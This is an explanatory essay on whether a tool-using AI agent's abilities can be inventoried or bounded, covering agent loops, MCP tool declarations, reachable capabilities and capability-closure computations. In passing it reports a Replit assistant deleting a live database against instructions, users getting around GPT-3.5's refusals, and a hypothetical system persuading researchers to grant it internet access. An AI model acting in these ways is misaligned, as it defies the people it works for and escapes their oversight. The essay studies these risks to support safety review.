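# Whether everything a tool-using AI agent can do can be listed or bounded

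## What would a complete inventory of an agent's abilities contain?

An AI agent is an AI model, today usually a large language model, that repeatedly chooses an action, calls an outside program to carry it out, and reads the result before choosing again. These outside programs, called tools, include file readers, web search and code interpreters, which run whatever programs the model writes. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and search archives. An agent with a few tools can often do things that none of those tools can do alone.

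People who deploy or regulate agents want to know in advance what a given agent can do. In a report on losing control of AI systems, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to consider every action that a resource given to an AI system could enable. Following that advice literally would require a complete inventory. It may be impossible to write one, and it might be enough to set a limit on what the agent can reach, or just to have good evidence that it lacks a particular ability. The first step is to define what the inventory would list.

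### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses that text to take actions. A program wrapped around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and descriptions of the tools. The model responds with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

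Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes an agent fixing failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. The model decides the order of these steps as it works. Using the result of one call as input to another in this way is called tool composition, and it is the reason we can infer so little about what an agent can do from a list of its tools. The tools may also change during the task. Anthropic's software includes a tool for finding and loading other tools, and Bolin notes that outside servers can change what they offer in the middle of a conversation.

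Suppose a choir keeps its rehearsal attendance in three files, for spring, summer and autumn. It gives an agent a file reader for those files, an interpreter that runs programs without an internet connection, and a messaging tool that can reach only the choir's secretary. When the secretary asks whether attendance is falling, the agent reads the files, writes a short program to average each season, and replies that autumn rehearsals drew a fifth fewer singers than spring ones. None of the three tools could do this alone, because the file reader cannot calculate, the interpreter cannot reach the secretary, and the messaging tool holds no attendance figures.

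### Tools, permissions, outcomes and tendencies

Four lists could be considered the inventory of this agent's abilities. The shortest is the list of its three tools. This list is easy to obtain, although tool descriptions have gaps (Anthropic warns developers not to rely on a tool's "read-only" label for security decisions). Counting tools is also a poor way to count abilities. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) points out that a single connector to the code-hosting service GitHub lets an agent both submit code and read other people's proposed changes, while several competing search tools all enable the same action.

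A list of permissions records the operations that the surrounding system allows. Anthropic's software lets a developer block a tool, approve it in advance, require human approval for each call, or allow only certain commands within it. Stix and colleagues describe an agent that can open a social media site and read posts but has no permission to publish any. Conversely, an agent may have permission to publish but no access to the site. Permission also does not imply skill. The choir's system allows the agent to run any program, including one that composes a good motet, but the model may not be able to write that program.

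A complete inventory would list the outcomes the agent could bring about. For example, the secretary could learn the trend, learn which rehearsal was emptiest, or receive a wrong figure. The full set of these outcomes, including those that need several tools or newly acquired ones, is the agent's reachable set.

What an agent tends to do, which researchers call its propensities, can differ widely from what it is able to do. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, cite the language model GPT-3.5, which usually refused to write offensive material but wrote it after users found a way round the refusals. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticises evaluations that confuse a propensity with a capability, or with a refusal, when the test situations differ in difficulty. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) offers materials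 for measuring propensities separately. Testers use instructions to push a system along a scale from −3 to +3 and score its responses against an interval, since a trait like risk aversion can be too strong or too weak for a task. A log of the choir agent's past messages would be evidence about its propensities but would reveal little about what it could do under different instructions.

### What "reliably" and "tried" leave open

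Since the early twentieth century, some philosophers have explained ability with a conditional: a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. Philosophers of AI have applied this idea to models, saying that a model can do something if there are some background conditions (a wording of the prompt, settings, surrounding software) under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. The word "reliably" excludes lucky successes, such as a program that prints random characters and happens to produce a correct proof. The condition about trying separates refusal from inability, since a model that declines to write an insult may still be able to write one.

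An inventory of an agent's abilities has to specify how reliably the agent must succeed at a task for it to count as an ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's chance of success within a fixed computing budget. A task counts as statistically impossible if that chance is below an extremely small threshold, and the model counts as capable if it is above a second threshold. Between the two, results are erratic. Someone has to choose the second threshold, because it can be anywhere between zero and one.

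The choice is harder for an agent because it can retry. An agent might succeed at a task in only one attempt in a hundred. If the attempts are independent and the agent can recognise success, as it can when software tests pass, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. Long chains of steps have the opposite effect. A job with 100 steps, each of which works 99% of the time, succeeds only 37% of the time. So whether a skill counts as an ability depends on how many attempts the agent is allowed and whether it can check its work.

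Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish reliability from average success. One of their measures takes the share *p* of runs in which an agent completes a task, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages over tasks. Agents that always succeed and agents that always fail both score 1, while an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. They also rerun tasks with broken tools, rearranged data and reworded requests. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. An inventory with a strict reliability threshold would therefore probably grow more slowly than headline scores. But a strict threshold is wrong for irreversible harm, because a single occurrence is enough to do the damage. The paper cites a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database against explicit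 instructions.

It is hard to tell whether a model is trying to do a task, because nobody can directly observe what it is aiming at. Under one proposed behavioural test, an output counts as an attempt if it changes when relevant parts of the input change and stays the same when irrelevant parts do. If a model that gives 57 for 23 plus 34 is adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer and rephrasing the question should not. This test works well for a single answer but is harder to apply to an agent's run, which may contain hundreds of steps, with detours. According to Anthropic, when the system denies a tool call, the model typically attempts another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The tester has to decide whether giving up after one denial counts as having tried.

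The conditional account also faces an old objection. Suppose a model's training was so effective that nothing could ever get it to try a certain thing. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to say it has the ability. The usual repair is to ask whether some action is open to the model such that, if it tried that action, the outcome would follow. This suits agents rather well because it covers by-products, such as when an assistant destroys data while trying to do something else.

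An entry in the inventory therefore has to include the conditions under which the agent can do something, as well as the action itself. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) asks evaluators to identify the exact system and its operational context, including settings, auxiliary tools and computing budget. For the choir agent, an entry might read, "This version of the model, with these three tools and at most fifty calls, reports the seasonal trend correctly in 95% of runs."

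### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Fixing the context brings up a further problem, because an agent can change its context. Sharkey and colleagues deal with this through the notion of an affordance, by which they mean a resource or opportunity for influencing the world that the environment makes available to a system. Internet access is an affordance. They then define three kinds of capability:

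- **Absolute capabilities** are the behaviours a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot in cold storage, which nobody has loaded onto a computer, still has the absolute capability to chat.
- **Contextual capabilities** are those it could exhibit right now, with its current affordances. A model that knows how to browse the web but has no connection is not contextually capable of browsing.
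- **Reachable capabilities** add whatever the system could do with affordances it could eventually obtain from where it stands. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to an online calculator.

Contextual abilities are a subset of reachable abilities, which are a subset of absolute abilities. Giving a system a new tool enlarges the contextual and reachable sets but not the absolute set. The reachable set can be much larger than the contextual one. Sharkey and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that can communicate only through a terminal to its researchers, but is capable enough to persuade them to give it internet access.

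For an inventory, the absolute set is too large to be of much use, since it covers what the choir agent would do with a bank account or a laboratory. The contextual set is too small, because it leaves out everything that lies one acquisition away. That leaves the reachable set, although its inner boundary is not sharp. An agent that already has a browser gets to the calculator by making a few more calls, and one could as well describe this as using an affordance it had all along. (Terms also vary between authors. Khoo and colleagues count an agent's own components, including the model, as affordances, and reserve "capability" for actions such as running code.)

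### Many sequences, few outcomes

An inventory of every way to use the tools would grow exponentially with the number of calls. With *k* tools there are *k*^*n* ordered sequences of *n* calls, so three tools give 27 sequences of three calls, 59,049 of ten, and about 3.5 billion of twenty. Anthropic's software sets no limit on the number of cycles unless the developer does. These figures are too low because they count only which tool is called. Each call also includes an input, and an interpreter accepts any program.

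Most of the sequences produce no new outcome, however. In a simplified version of the choir agent, each tool does one fixed thing. *Read* opens the autumn file. *Compute* works out the average if the agent has read the file, and otherwise does nothing. *Send* gives the secretary the average if the agent has computed it, the file if the agent has only read it, and otherwise nothing. An outcome is what the secretary ends up holding, ignoring duplicates. Of the 27 three-call sequences, 20 deliver nothing, six deliver the raw file, and one (read, compute, send) delivers the average. Four calls make one more outcome possible, in which the secretary gets the file and later the average. Longer sequences add no others, so the 59,049 ten-call sequences produce only these four outcomes.

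The collapse happens because repeated calls add nothing and reading leaves the outside world unchanged. Because of the second fact, Anthropic's software can run read-only tools at the same time, but it runs tools that modify things one after another to avoid conflicts.

But the count of four holds only while the inputs are fixed. If the interpreter can again run any program, the secretary could receive any text that a program can produce. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 100^1000 possible messages of 1,000 characters alone. The same outcomes can also be sorted into just two: "the secretary learns whether attendance fell" and "the secretary does not". The length of an inventory therefore depends on how finely its author describes the world. Khoo and colleagues list only 13 capabilities for all agentic systems, but one of them, "code execution", covers everything a program might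 do.

### Listing, bounding and ruling out

The most ambitious inventory would list every state the agent can reach. This may be feasible in some settings. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) proves that an observer can discover all the capabilities of a certain kind of planning agent with probability 1. The proof assumes a fixed vocabulary for describing situations, capabilities with deterministic effects that the vocabulary can express, an ability to move between situations that the vocabulary describes identically, and unlimited observations. An agent that writes its own programs and picks up new tools is far from meeting these conditions.

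A more modest aim is to bound the set of things the agent can do from above, by describing a larger set that certainly contains it. In the choir's case, if the tools work as described and the agent can acquire no others, the secretary is the only person it can contact, whatever program it runs. Establishing this doesn't require listing the messages it could send. But the bound is loose, because it also admits analyses that the model could never produce.

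An even more modest goal is to rule out one named ability. A complete list would settle whether the agent has that ability, and a bound would rule it out if it lies outside the bound. If it lies inside, failed tests are not enough, because, as Sharkey and colleagues observe, testing behaviour can show that a system has an ability but cannot conclusively show that it lacks one. Ruling the ability out then requires an inability argument, a structured case that the system cannot do the thing even if it or its user tries. That case can be short. For example, if the choir also met last winter, but someone later lost the only attendance sheet and the agent can reach no other record of the figures, the agent might guess them correctly but cannot report them reliably.

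## Does a list of tools show what an agent can do?

A list of tools is the shortest candidate for an inventory of what an agent can do, and many agents already have one in machine-readable form. These agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside programs. Each of these programs, called a server, offers one or more tools, and the software around the model requests a list of them. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. If such lists were a good guide to what agents can do, most of the work of writing an inventory would already be done.

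### What a tool entry declares

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the current version of the standard, in which an entry gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema. The input schema formally specifies the data the tool accepts, such as "two numbers, called a and b". The entry can also include an output schema and annotations, which are labels describing the tool's behaviour. Model Context Protocol's guide to the protocol's Ruby software, also titled *Tools*, has an example of a tool labelled as read-only and not destructive. Under the standard, client software is supposed to distrust these labels unless they come from a trusted server.

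Two of the standard's examples show how little a tool's entry can reveal. One tool, *calculate_sum*, adds two numbers. Another, *execute_sql*, takes the name of a region and a query, and runs the query on a database. Both entries have a name, a few words of description and two inputs, but the query can be any text in SQL, a language for reading, combining, changing and deleting records. The agent can delete records only if the account that runs the query has the right to, and a tool entry has no field for the account's rights.

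The tool list for the choir's agent would have three entries. The file reader takes a file name, the interpreter takes a program, and the messaging tool takes a text. The developer might or might not mention in a description that messages go only to the secretary. Nothing in the list refers to averages or trends.

### Four gaps in the declarations

In *Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces*, Pelov (2026) examines what someone can safely conclude from an MCP entry and finds four gaps. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper of the body that develops internet standards, and expires in January 2027.

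A tool's entry in the list does not show whether it is complete. The standard allows strict schemas for both input and output, but it also allows an input schema that accepts any object, with no output schema and only a prose description of what the tool does. If a detail is missing, the reader cannot tell whether it does not apply or the developer left it out, so a cautious security policy has to assume the worst about every tool.

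Only a tool's provider attests that the tool behaves as its entry declares. Clients are advised, but not required, to check structured results against the output schema. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the entries are wrong. The researchers used a language model to compare 19,200 pairs of descriptions and code from 2,214 servers. Because such models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, they asked once whether each pair matched and once whether it conflicted, and added a further step to settle disagreements. About 10% of the pairs were inconsistent. Most of these descriptions included something the code did not do, which would make an inventory too long. Others left out something the code did. In one illustration, a tool for looking up the weather also saves the city in the user's history, updates a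 profile and sends a report to an analytics service.

Their definition of honesty requires a tool's declared functions to match its real ones exactly, but its real side effects only have to be among those declared. A tool can meet this definition even if writing to disk is among its declared side effects and it never does so. The declared side effects are therefore an upper bound, which is easier to provide than an exact list and is mostly what a safety reviewer needs.

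A provider can also change an entry after someone has reviewed it. Entries have no version number or digital fingerprint, so nothing ties the description a reviewer approved to the one in force when the agent calls the tool. A revision of the standard came out 25 days after Pelov's draft. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the list may no longer vary from one connection to another, and servers must state how long a copy should stay fresh. These changes make the list steadier, but a provider can still change an entry, and entries still have no fingerprint.

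Finally, errors come back as free text. A booking tool might return the message that the departure date must be in the future, which a language model can easily read and act on. But there is no place to declare a fixed set of error codes, or to state whether a failed call had partly completed. If a payment tool fails halfway, a security program has to interpret the error text to determine whether the money moved.

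Pelov proposes distinguishing two classes of tool, which he calls "capabilities", though elsewhere in this subject a capability is something an agent can achieve. A bounded capability has a stable contract and schemas that fully describe its inputs, outputs and errors, so a program can check whether a call conforms without interpreting it. A dynamic capability has a deliberately open-ended interface, such as a question in ordinary language. Many bounded tools look dynamic because MCP has no way to mark the difference. With complete contracts, software could check whether one tool's output is a valid input for another. At present a model has to judge, and two security systems could reach different decisions about the same call.

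The draft raises the question of whether such a class would be worthwhile but proposes no mechanism for it, although Pelov reports having built a prototype. Even a finished mechanism would leave a larger problem, because boundedness concerns the interface and, as Pelov says explicitly, does not make a tool's side effects predictable. A code interpreter could arguably qualify as bounded, since it takes a program as input and returns text or an error code. Even a perfect contract for it would not specify what the programs do.

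### One entry for every program

An adding tool and an interpreter both accept infinitely many inputs. The sentence "it returns the sum of *a* and *b*" covers everything the adding tool does, but no comparable sentence covers the interpreter, because its input is itself the description of an operation. One program makes it add numbers, another makes it sort names, and a third makes it act as an interpreter for another language. Its single entry in a list of tools stands for every program that someone can write within its limits of time, memory, files and network access.

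This makes the length of a tool list nearly meaningless. If the choir's developer added a calculator, a spell-checker and a chart-drawing tool, the list would grow from three entries to six, but the agent would gain little because it could already write programs to do all three jobs. If the developer removed the interpreter, the list would shrink by only one entry, but the agent could no longer do any calculation that the model can't do unaided. If the developer gave the interpreter an internet connection, the list might not change, but the agent could contact people other than the secretary.

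So the entry for an interpreter says almost nothing about what an agent can do with it unless the reader also knows the interpreter's limits, which are often set outside the entry. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) notes that a server on a user's own computer typically runs with that user's file permissions, whatever its tools appear to offer. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a 2025 report from the US standards agency NIST, describes code execution as "otherwise plausibly unlimited" and observes that developers often constrain it.

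General-purpose tools are also becoming more common. Stein separates tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that act on the outside world. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use, mainly because of growth in tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The study estimates use from downloads and does not observe whether an agent then called the tool. Like an interpreter, a browser is a single entry on a list of tools, but it lets an agent do whatever the websites behind it allow.

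### Agents that make or find their tools

A list also goes out of date when agents write new tools. Two systems from 2023 established this pattern. Voyager, an agent by Wang and colleagues, played the video game Minecraft by writing short programs. It ran each program, corrected it using the game's feedback and error messages, and saved working programs in a library. Later it looked up saved programs by their descriptions and combined them into new ones. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai and colleagues had a strong model write and test a small program for a type of problem. A cheaper model then reused the program on other problems of that type.

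By 2026 this had become ordinary engineering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a university textbook, includes managing skills among the routine jobs of the software around a model, alongside writing prompts and calling tools. Finding tools is routine too. In the *MCPWorld* (2025) test environment, client software automatically discovers a server's tools when it connects. Coding agents also help write the tools that other agents use. Stein detected AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026. This means that the supply of tools depends less and less on how fast people can program. It does not show that agents were equipping themselves, since people presumably directed much of that work.

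When an agent writes a program in its own interpreter and saves it, it gains no new access, since it could have run that program anyway, but it becomes more reliable. In a 100-step job whose steps each work 99% of the time, handing 90 of them to tested programs that never fail raises the chance of success from 37% to 90%. The agent can thus become reliable enough to count as able to do the job without any change in its permissions. A tool from an outside server, by contrast, may give the agent access it never had, for instance to a payment service. To know whether a list of tools will stay valid, a reviewer therefore has to ask whether the agent can save its own work and whether it can connect to new servers.

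### Sorting tools into kinds

If individual tools are too numerous and change too fast to list, a list of kinds of tool might last longer. NIST held a workshop with about 140 experts in January 2025 to work towards such a taxonomy. The participants proposed seven ways to classify tools, including by function, access, risk, reliability and how easily someone can monitor their effects. They did not settle on one, and some suggested combining several.

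The report then gives two examples. One sorts tools by purpose into eleven types, under the headings of perception, reasoning and action. The other sorts agents by what their tools may change (nothing, some things under constraints, or anything) and by whether they work in a trusted environment. A research agent that only reads the open internet falls under "read only" and "untrusted", while a coding agent might write freely in a trusted repository. The second scheme is more informative for judging how much an agent can do, because it includes limits that a tool's name leaves out. But a reviewer can't apply it from the tool list alone, without knowing how the agent is deployed.

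Khoo and colleagues wrote the Agentic Risk and Capability framework for organisations that manage many agents. They classified what agents can do by capability instead of by tool, because safety rules for each tool would soon be obsolete and would treat similar tools inconsistently. The framework has thirteen capabilities in three groups: cognitive ones such as planning, interaction ones such as making payments, and operational ones such as running code. It links each capability to risks and safeguards, and Khoo and colleagues expect the register of risks to need continual updating.

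Categories like these help a reviewer check for obvious omissions, but they do not list the possible outcomes, and a tool can fit more than one category. NIST puts calculators under reasoning and sandboxed code interpreters under action. The choir's interpreter works as a calculator when it averages attendance, but it would be doing more than calculating if it rewrote the attendance files.

Surveys of published tools have a related weakness, because the most open-ended tools are the hardest to survey. The largest study by number of entries covered 67,057, but *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that it examined only registry descriptions and never ran a server. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) did connect to servers and collected 1,856 tools from 100 projects, but it left out projects that generate their tool definitions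 while running. That exclusion is sensible for a study of fixed descriptions, but it means the results cannot be extended to agents whose tools change as they work.

### Can anyone list the uses of a screwdriver?

Some theorists believe that nobody could list all the uses of even a simple tool, however well it is described. The biologist Stuart Kauffman has argued this for years, more recently with the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologist Johannes Jaeger. Their favourite example is a screwdriver, which can drive screws, open paint cans, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. It can also be tied to a stick to spear fish, and the owner can rent out the spear for 5% of the catch.

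*Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) argues that no algorithm can list all of a tool's uses, because their number is indefinite and, unlike whole numbers, they have no natural order. *The World Is Not a Theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021) adds that one use cannot be deduced from another. For example, someone who knows that an engine block makes a good paperweight cannot infer from this that its corners will crack coconuts. The paper also points out that new uses appear as the world changes, since nobody in 1265 could have used a screwdriver to short-circuit an electrical connection.

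The premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from them. A program can list things without anyone knowing how many there are, for example by testing the whole numbers one at a time and printing those with a certain property. The things also don't need a natural order, since alphabetical order will do. A program that printed every possible string of letters, starting with the shortest, would eventually print "spear a fish", along with every other use that anyone could describe in writing. Kauffman and Roli answer a similar objection by saying that real numbers are built from a known alphabet of digits, while the symbols for future uses do not exist yet. But new uses rarely need new letters. The phrase "short an electrical connection" would have meant nothing in 1265, but the same program would still have printed it.

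That list would be useless because it would be almost entirely gibberish. Picking out the real uses requires a test, and nobody can write one without first deciding what counts as a use, for whom, and to what end. For example, someone has to decide whether renting out the spear is a use of the screwdriver or of the fishing rights, and whether opening a red can and opening a blue can are one use or two. The argument shows that "all the uses" has no definite meaning until someone settles questions like these, but not that a list must remain incomplete afterwards. The simplified choir agent had exactly four outcomes once its inputs were fixed and an outcome was defined as what the secretary ends up holding.

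The premise about deduction weakens in the same way. That an engine block can crack coconuts follows from the block being hard and sharp-cornered and the coconut being breakable, though not from the block's use as a paperweight. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, grant that a planning program could find this use if it had those facts and a suitable rule, but they object that nobody can supply all the relevant facts and rules in advance.

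In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) chose a way of describing household objects and then listed uses for them. They divided 3,816 objects from eight kinds of room into parts, recorded properties such as rigidity and sharpness, and had the model GPT-5.2 write down what each part could be used for, including unusual emergency uses. This produced 157,427 uses. Finer parts or a different model would have given a different number, so the list is usable but depends on how the objects were described, and it is nowhere near a complete list of what they can do.

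Much of the screwdriver argument still applies to agents despite this criticism. A developer can fix the goals for one job but not for every user, and a malicious user will bring goals that the developer never considered. New things to combine with old tools also keep appearing, such as a new website that an old browser can open. An inventory can therefore be complete only for stated goals, a stated level of detail and a stated set of things within reach. This is less of an obstacle for someone who wants to rule out one named harm, because naming the harm fixes the goal. The screwdriver argument does not settle whether a computer could then work out what the known tools can achieve.

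### Can an algorithm find a new use?

Roli and colleagues go on to argue that a living thing can notice that an object would be useful because it has needs. An algorithm, in their view, has no needs and works only with the categories its makers gave it. It can recombine these in enormous numbers of ways, like toy bricks, but it cannot add something from outside the set, as a person could by bringing sticky tape and a cutter. They write that "algorithms cannot jury-rig", and they extend this claim to robots and to systems that learn from data. They also argue that discovery depends on non-algorithmic insights even in mathematics.

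If this were true, an agent would be easier to bound, because it could never find a use outside its original categories. Evidence from 2026 gives little reason to rely on it. The robotics system in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (2026) starts with a stored list of what objects allow. When the list falls short for a task, the system uses a model that handles images and text to propose additions. In one example, it adds "traversable" to "movable" and "supportable". The evidence against the claim is stronger in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

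*CreativityBench* appears to point the other way. Each task describes a household problem and a set of objects, and the model has to pick the object and the part of it that solve the problem. Ten models chose the right object 51% of the time on average, but the right part only 19% of the time. They did worse when the solution was uncommon. These models, up to GPT-5.2, are no longer the strongest. The scoring also accepts only one answer per task, which another model had judged to be the best, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been workable. GPT-5.2 wrote the catalogue from which the answers came, which suggests that a model can come up with unusual uses, but the tested models had difficulty selecting the right use for a particular situation.

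In the view of Roli and colleagues, a learning system's categories are still implicit in its design and training even when it succeeds, and people could have deduced a surprising result but failed to. A commenter in the forum discussion *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* disputes a related claim, that algorithms have no internal history to act from, by pointing to the billions of learned values in a language model. A more serious problem is that if everything a model could ever write counts as implicit in its training, no result could refute the claim about implicit categories, and that claim no longer rules out any result. A new proof or a new way to open a coconut would count as "not truly new" but would work just as well.

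A narrower version of the argument remains open. According to the notes for *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, a July 2026 episode of the Brain Inspired podcast, organisms differ from AI in judging which problems are worth solving. People chose the Unique Games Conjecture as a target, and *CreativityBench* gave its tasks a goal, so neither result shows that a machine can decide for itself what matters. But an agent usually gets its goal from a user, which removes the only limit this version of the argument would place on what the agent can do.

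## Can everything the tools reach be computed?

Once the tools, goals and level of detail are fixed, a computer may be able to work out everything an agent can achieve. This depends mainly on whether the agent can create new things and lose old ones. If the agent has a finite list of abilities, a complete set of rules for combining them and no way to lose any, a short program can find everything it can achieve almost instantly. If the agent can create files, accounts or helper programs and share rights over them, no program can work out what is achievable in every such system, although people can still do so for many individual systems.

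### When someone has written down every rule

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a system by a finite set of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule is a pair (*S*, *T*), meaning that a system with every capability in *S* also gains every capability in *T*. Spera calls this structure a capability hypergraph. An ordinary graph, in which each arrow runs from one point to another, cannot express that gaining a capability requires two others together, unless it includes extra points to represent combinations.

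The closure of a starting set *A*, written cl(*A*), contains everything derivable from *A* with these rules. The computation starts with *C*₀ = *A*. Each round adds the results *T* of every rule whose preconditions *S* lie within the current set *C*ᵢ, which gives *C*ᵢ₊₁. The computation stops when a round adds nothing. Every earlier round adds at least one capability, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of capabilities.

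Spera's example is an assistant that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities, understanding the traveller's request and retrieving their profile, and has eight rules.

| Round | Rules that apply | Capabilities so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2 |
| 1 | request → flight search, hotel search, visa check | 5 |
| 2 | profile + flight search + hotel search → price comparison | 6 |
| 3 | price comparison + visa check → flight booking; price comparison → hotel booking | 8 |
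| 4 | flight booking + hotel booking → itinerary; flight booking → insurance; hotel booking → local activities | 11 |
| 5 | flight booking + hotel booking + insurance → discounted bundle | 12 |

After five rounds the assistant has all twelve capabilities. Without the profile, it would have stopped at the two searches and the visa check.

Spera's algorithm avoids the wasted effort of going through every rule in every round by giving each rule a counter that starts at the number of its preconditions. When the system gains a capability, the algorithm lowers the counter of every rule that requires it by one, and a rule applies once its counter reaches zero. The bundle's counter starts at three and drops by one each for the flight booking, the hotel booking and the insurance. With *n* capabilities and *m* rules that each have at most *k* capabilities on either side, the work grows in proportion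 to *n* + *mk*. Ten thousand capabilities and a hundred thousand rules with *k* = 5 would take about half a million basic steps, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

In this setting, the closure is exactly the inventory, because a goal has a plan if and only if it is in the closure. Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski proved the equivalent result for logic programs in 1976.

The result depends on the accuracy and completeness of the rules. In this model, the system never loses a capability it has gained. If the choir's agent had enough money to hire a hall or buy a piano, but not both, the closure would still contain both. This overestimates what the agent can do, so the closure is still a valid upper bound. A missing rule is worse, because the closure may then omit something the agent can do. Tool descriptions with undeclared side effects cause this error. An interpreter can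 run infinitely many programs, so somebody also has to decide how to summarise them as a finite list of capabilities.

### Safe apart, unsafe together

A system may reach a forbidden outcome even if a developer has checked that none of its parts can. Spera proves this with three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, where *f* is forbidden and the only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*. Then cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁} and cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, so *u*₁ and *u*₂ are each safe alone, but cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which is unsafe.

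For example, the choir might keep notes on its singers' health that must not leave the choir. One agent can read the notes but cannot send messages, and a second can email anyone but cannot open the notes. Neither can leak the notes alone, but if the first can pass text to the second, the notes can get out.

This cannot happen if every rule has just one precondition. Anything the combined set reaches then traces back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability, and whichever part contributed that capability could have reached the same result alone. In the Paris example, the request alone leads to four capabilities (counting itself) and the profile alone leads to one, but together they lead to twelve.

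Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied this kind of escalation for decades. Approving tools or agents one at a time gives no assurance that the combination is safe. If the rules are known, one can check the combination by computing its closure, which takes little computation. In the model, every subset of a safe set is also safe, so removing a tool never creates a new danger.

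Spera examined 900 records of tasks that used several tools to find out how common joint preconditions are. In 42.6% of them, at least one step depended on several earlier capabilities together. The rate was 47.4% in records from ToolBench and 36.5% in records from TaskBench, both public collections from 2023. An automated rule produced the ToolBench labels, while the TaskBench labels came mostly from task diagrams in the collection itself. Two people labelled a tenth of the ToolBench records by hand and mostly agreed with each other, but this does not show that the rule's labels matched theirs. Spera planned to repeat the count on two more collections with independent labels, AgentBench and Gorilla, but those results were still pending. Most joint preconditions are harmless, such as needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary, so the 42.6% figure does not measure how often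 tasks are dangerous.

### Three stronger theorems that do not hold

Spera also claims stronger results, including a complete audit of what a system could safely acquire. Several of these results are wrong, and the three-element example refutes two of them.

The first error concerns which new capabilities would add most to a system. Spera claims that the growth of the closure is submodular, or has diminishing returns, so adding a capability to a larger set never enlarges the closure by more than adding it to a smaller one. But here the returns increase. Adding *u*₂ to an empty set enlarges the closure by one, while adding it to {*u*₁} enlarges it by two, because *u*₁ and *u*₂ together also yield *f*.

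If the claim were true, a greedy method that repeatedly picks the capability with the largest immediate gain would always get at least 63% of the best possible total. Otherwise, the method can fail badly. Suppose *u*₁ and *u*₂ together unlock 100 further capabilities but neither unlocks anything alone, while *d*₁ and *d*₂ each unlock one. With two picks, the greedy method would choose *d*₁ and *d*₂ and gain four capabilities, when *u*₁ and *u*₂ would have given 102. An auditor using this method to find the most consequential additions would rank *u*₁ and *u*₂ below *d*₁ and *d*₂.

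The audit relies on a second claim, which Spera calls the first-step lemma, that any safe addition from outside the closure must be the one missing precondition of some rule. An auditor could then find every safe first step by looking for rules that are one precondition short. Now suppose that the system starts with nothing and that *f* is harmless. The only rule lacks two preconditions, so the auditor finds no first step. Yet adding *u*₁ is safe, and adding *u*₂ afterwards gives *f*. The proof wrongly assumes that the closure can grow only when a rule applies, but here it grows because *u*₁ has joined it. The audit also includes a separate list of the highest-scoring additions, which might happen to contain *u*₁, but that list does not make the audit complete.

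The audit is easy to repair if the system can acquire any capability directly. To check whether *g* is safe to acquire, the auditor adds *g* to the starting set and checks whether the closure contains anything forbidden. If a longer route to *g* is safe, the direct one is too, because everything it leads to can also be reached by the longer route. The audit then takes one closure computation per capability. If the system can acquire only some capabilities directly, and some of these are dangerous together, the auditor may have to try many combinations.

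The third error is in the opposite direction. An unsafe set is minimal if removing any one member makes it safe. Spera calls recognising such sets coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method exists unless P = NP, a possibility that most complexity theorists reject. But one fast method is to compute the closure of the set once, and then once more for each member with that member removed. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets, however, can take very long. Suppose a forbidden outcome requires 15 ingredients, and the system can get each ingredient directly or through either of two suppliers. That makes 46 capabilities and 31 rules, but more than 14 million minimal unsafe sets (3^15). So even in this favourable case, checking whether one configuration is safe can be quick while listing all the dangerous ones is impractical.

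The abstract also presents three extensions as finished, but a later section describes them as open problems. None of this affects the definitions, the linear-time algorithm or the three-element proof.

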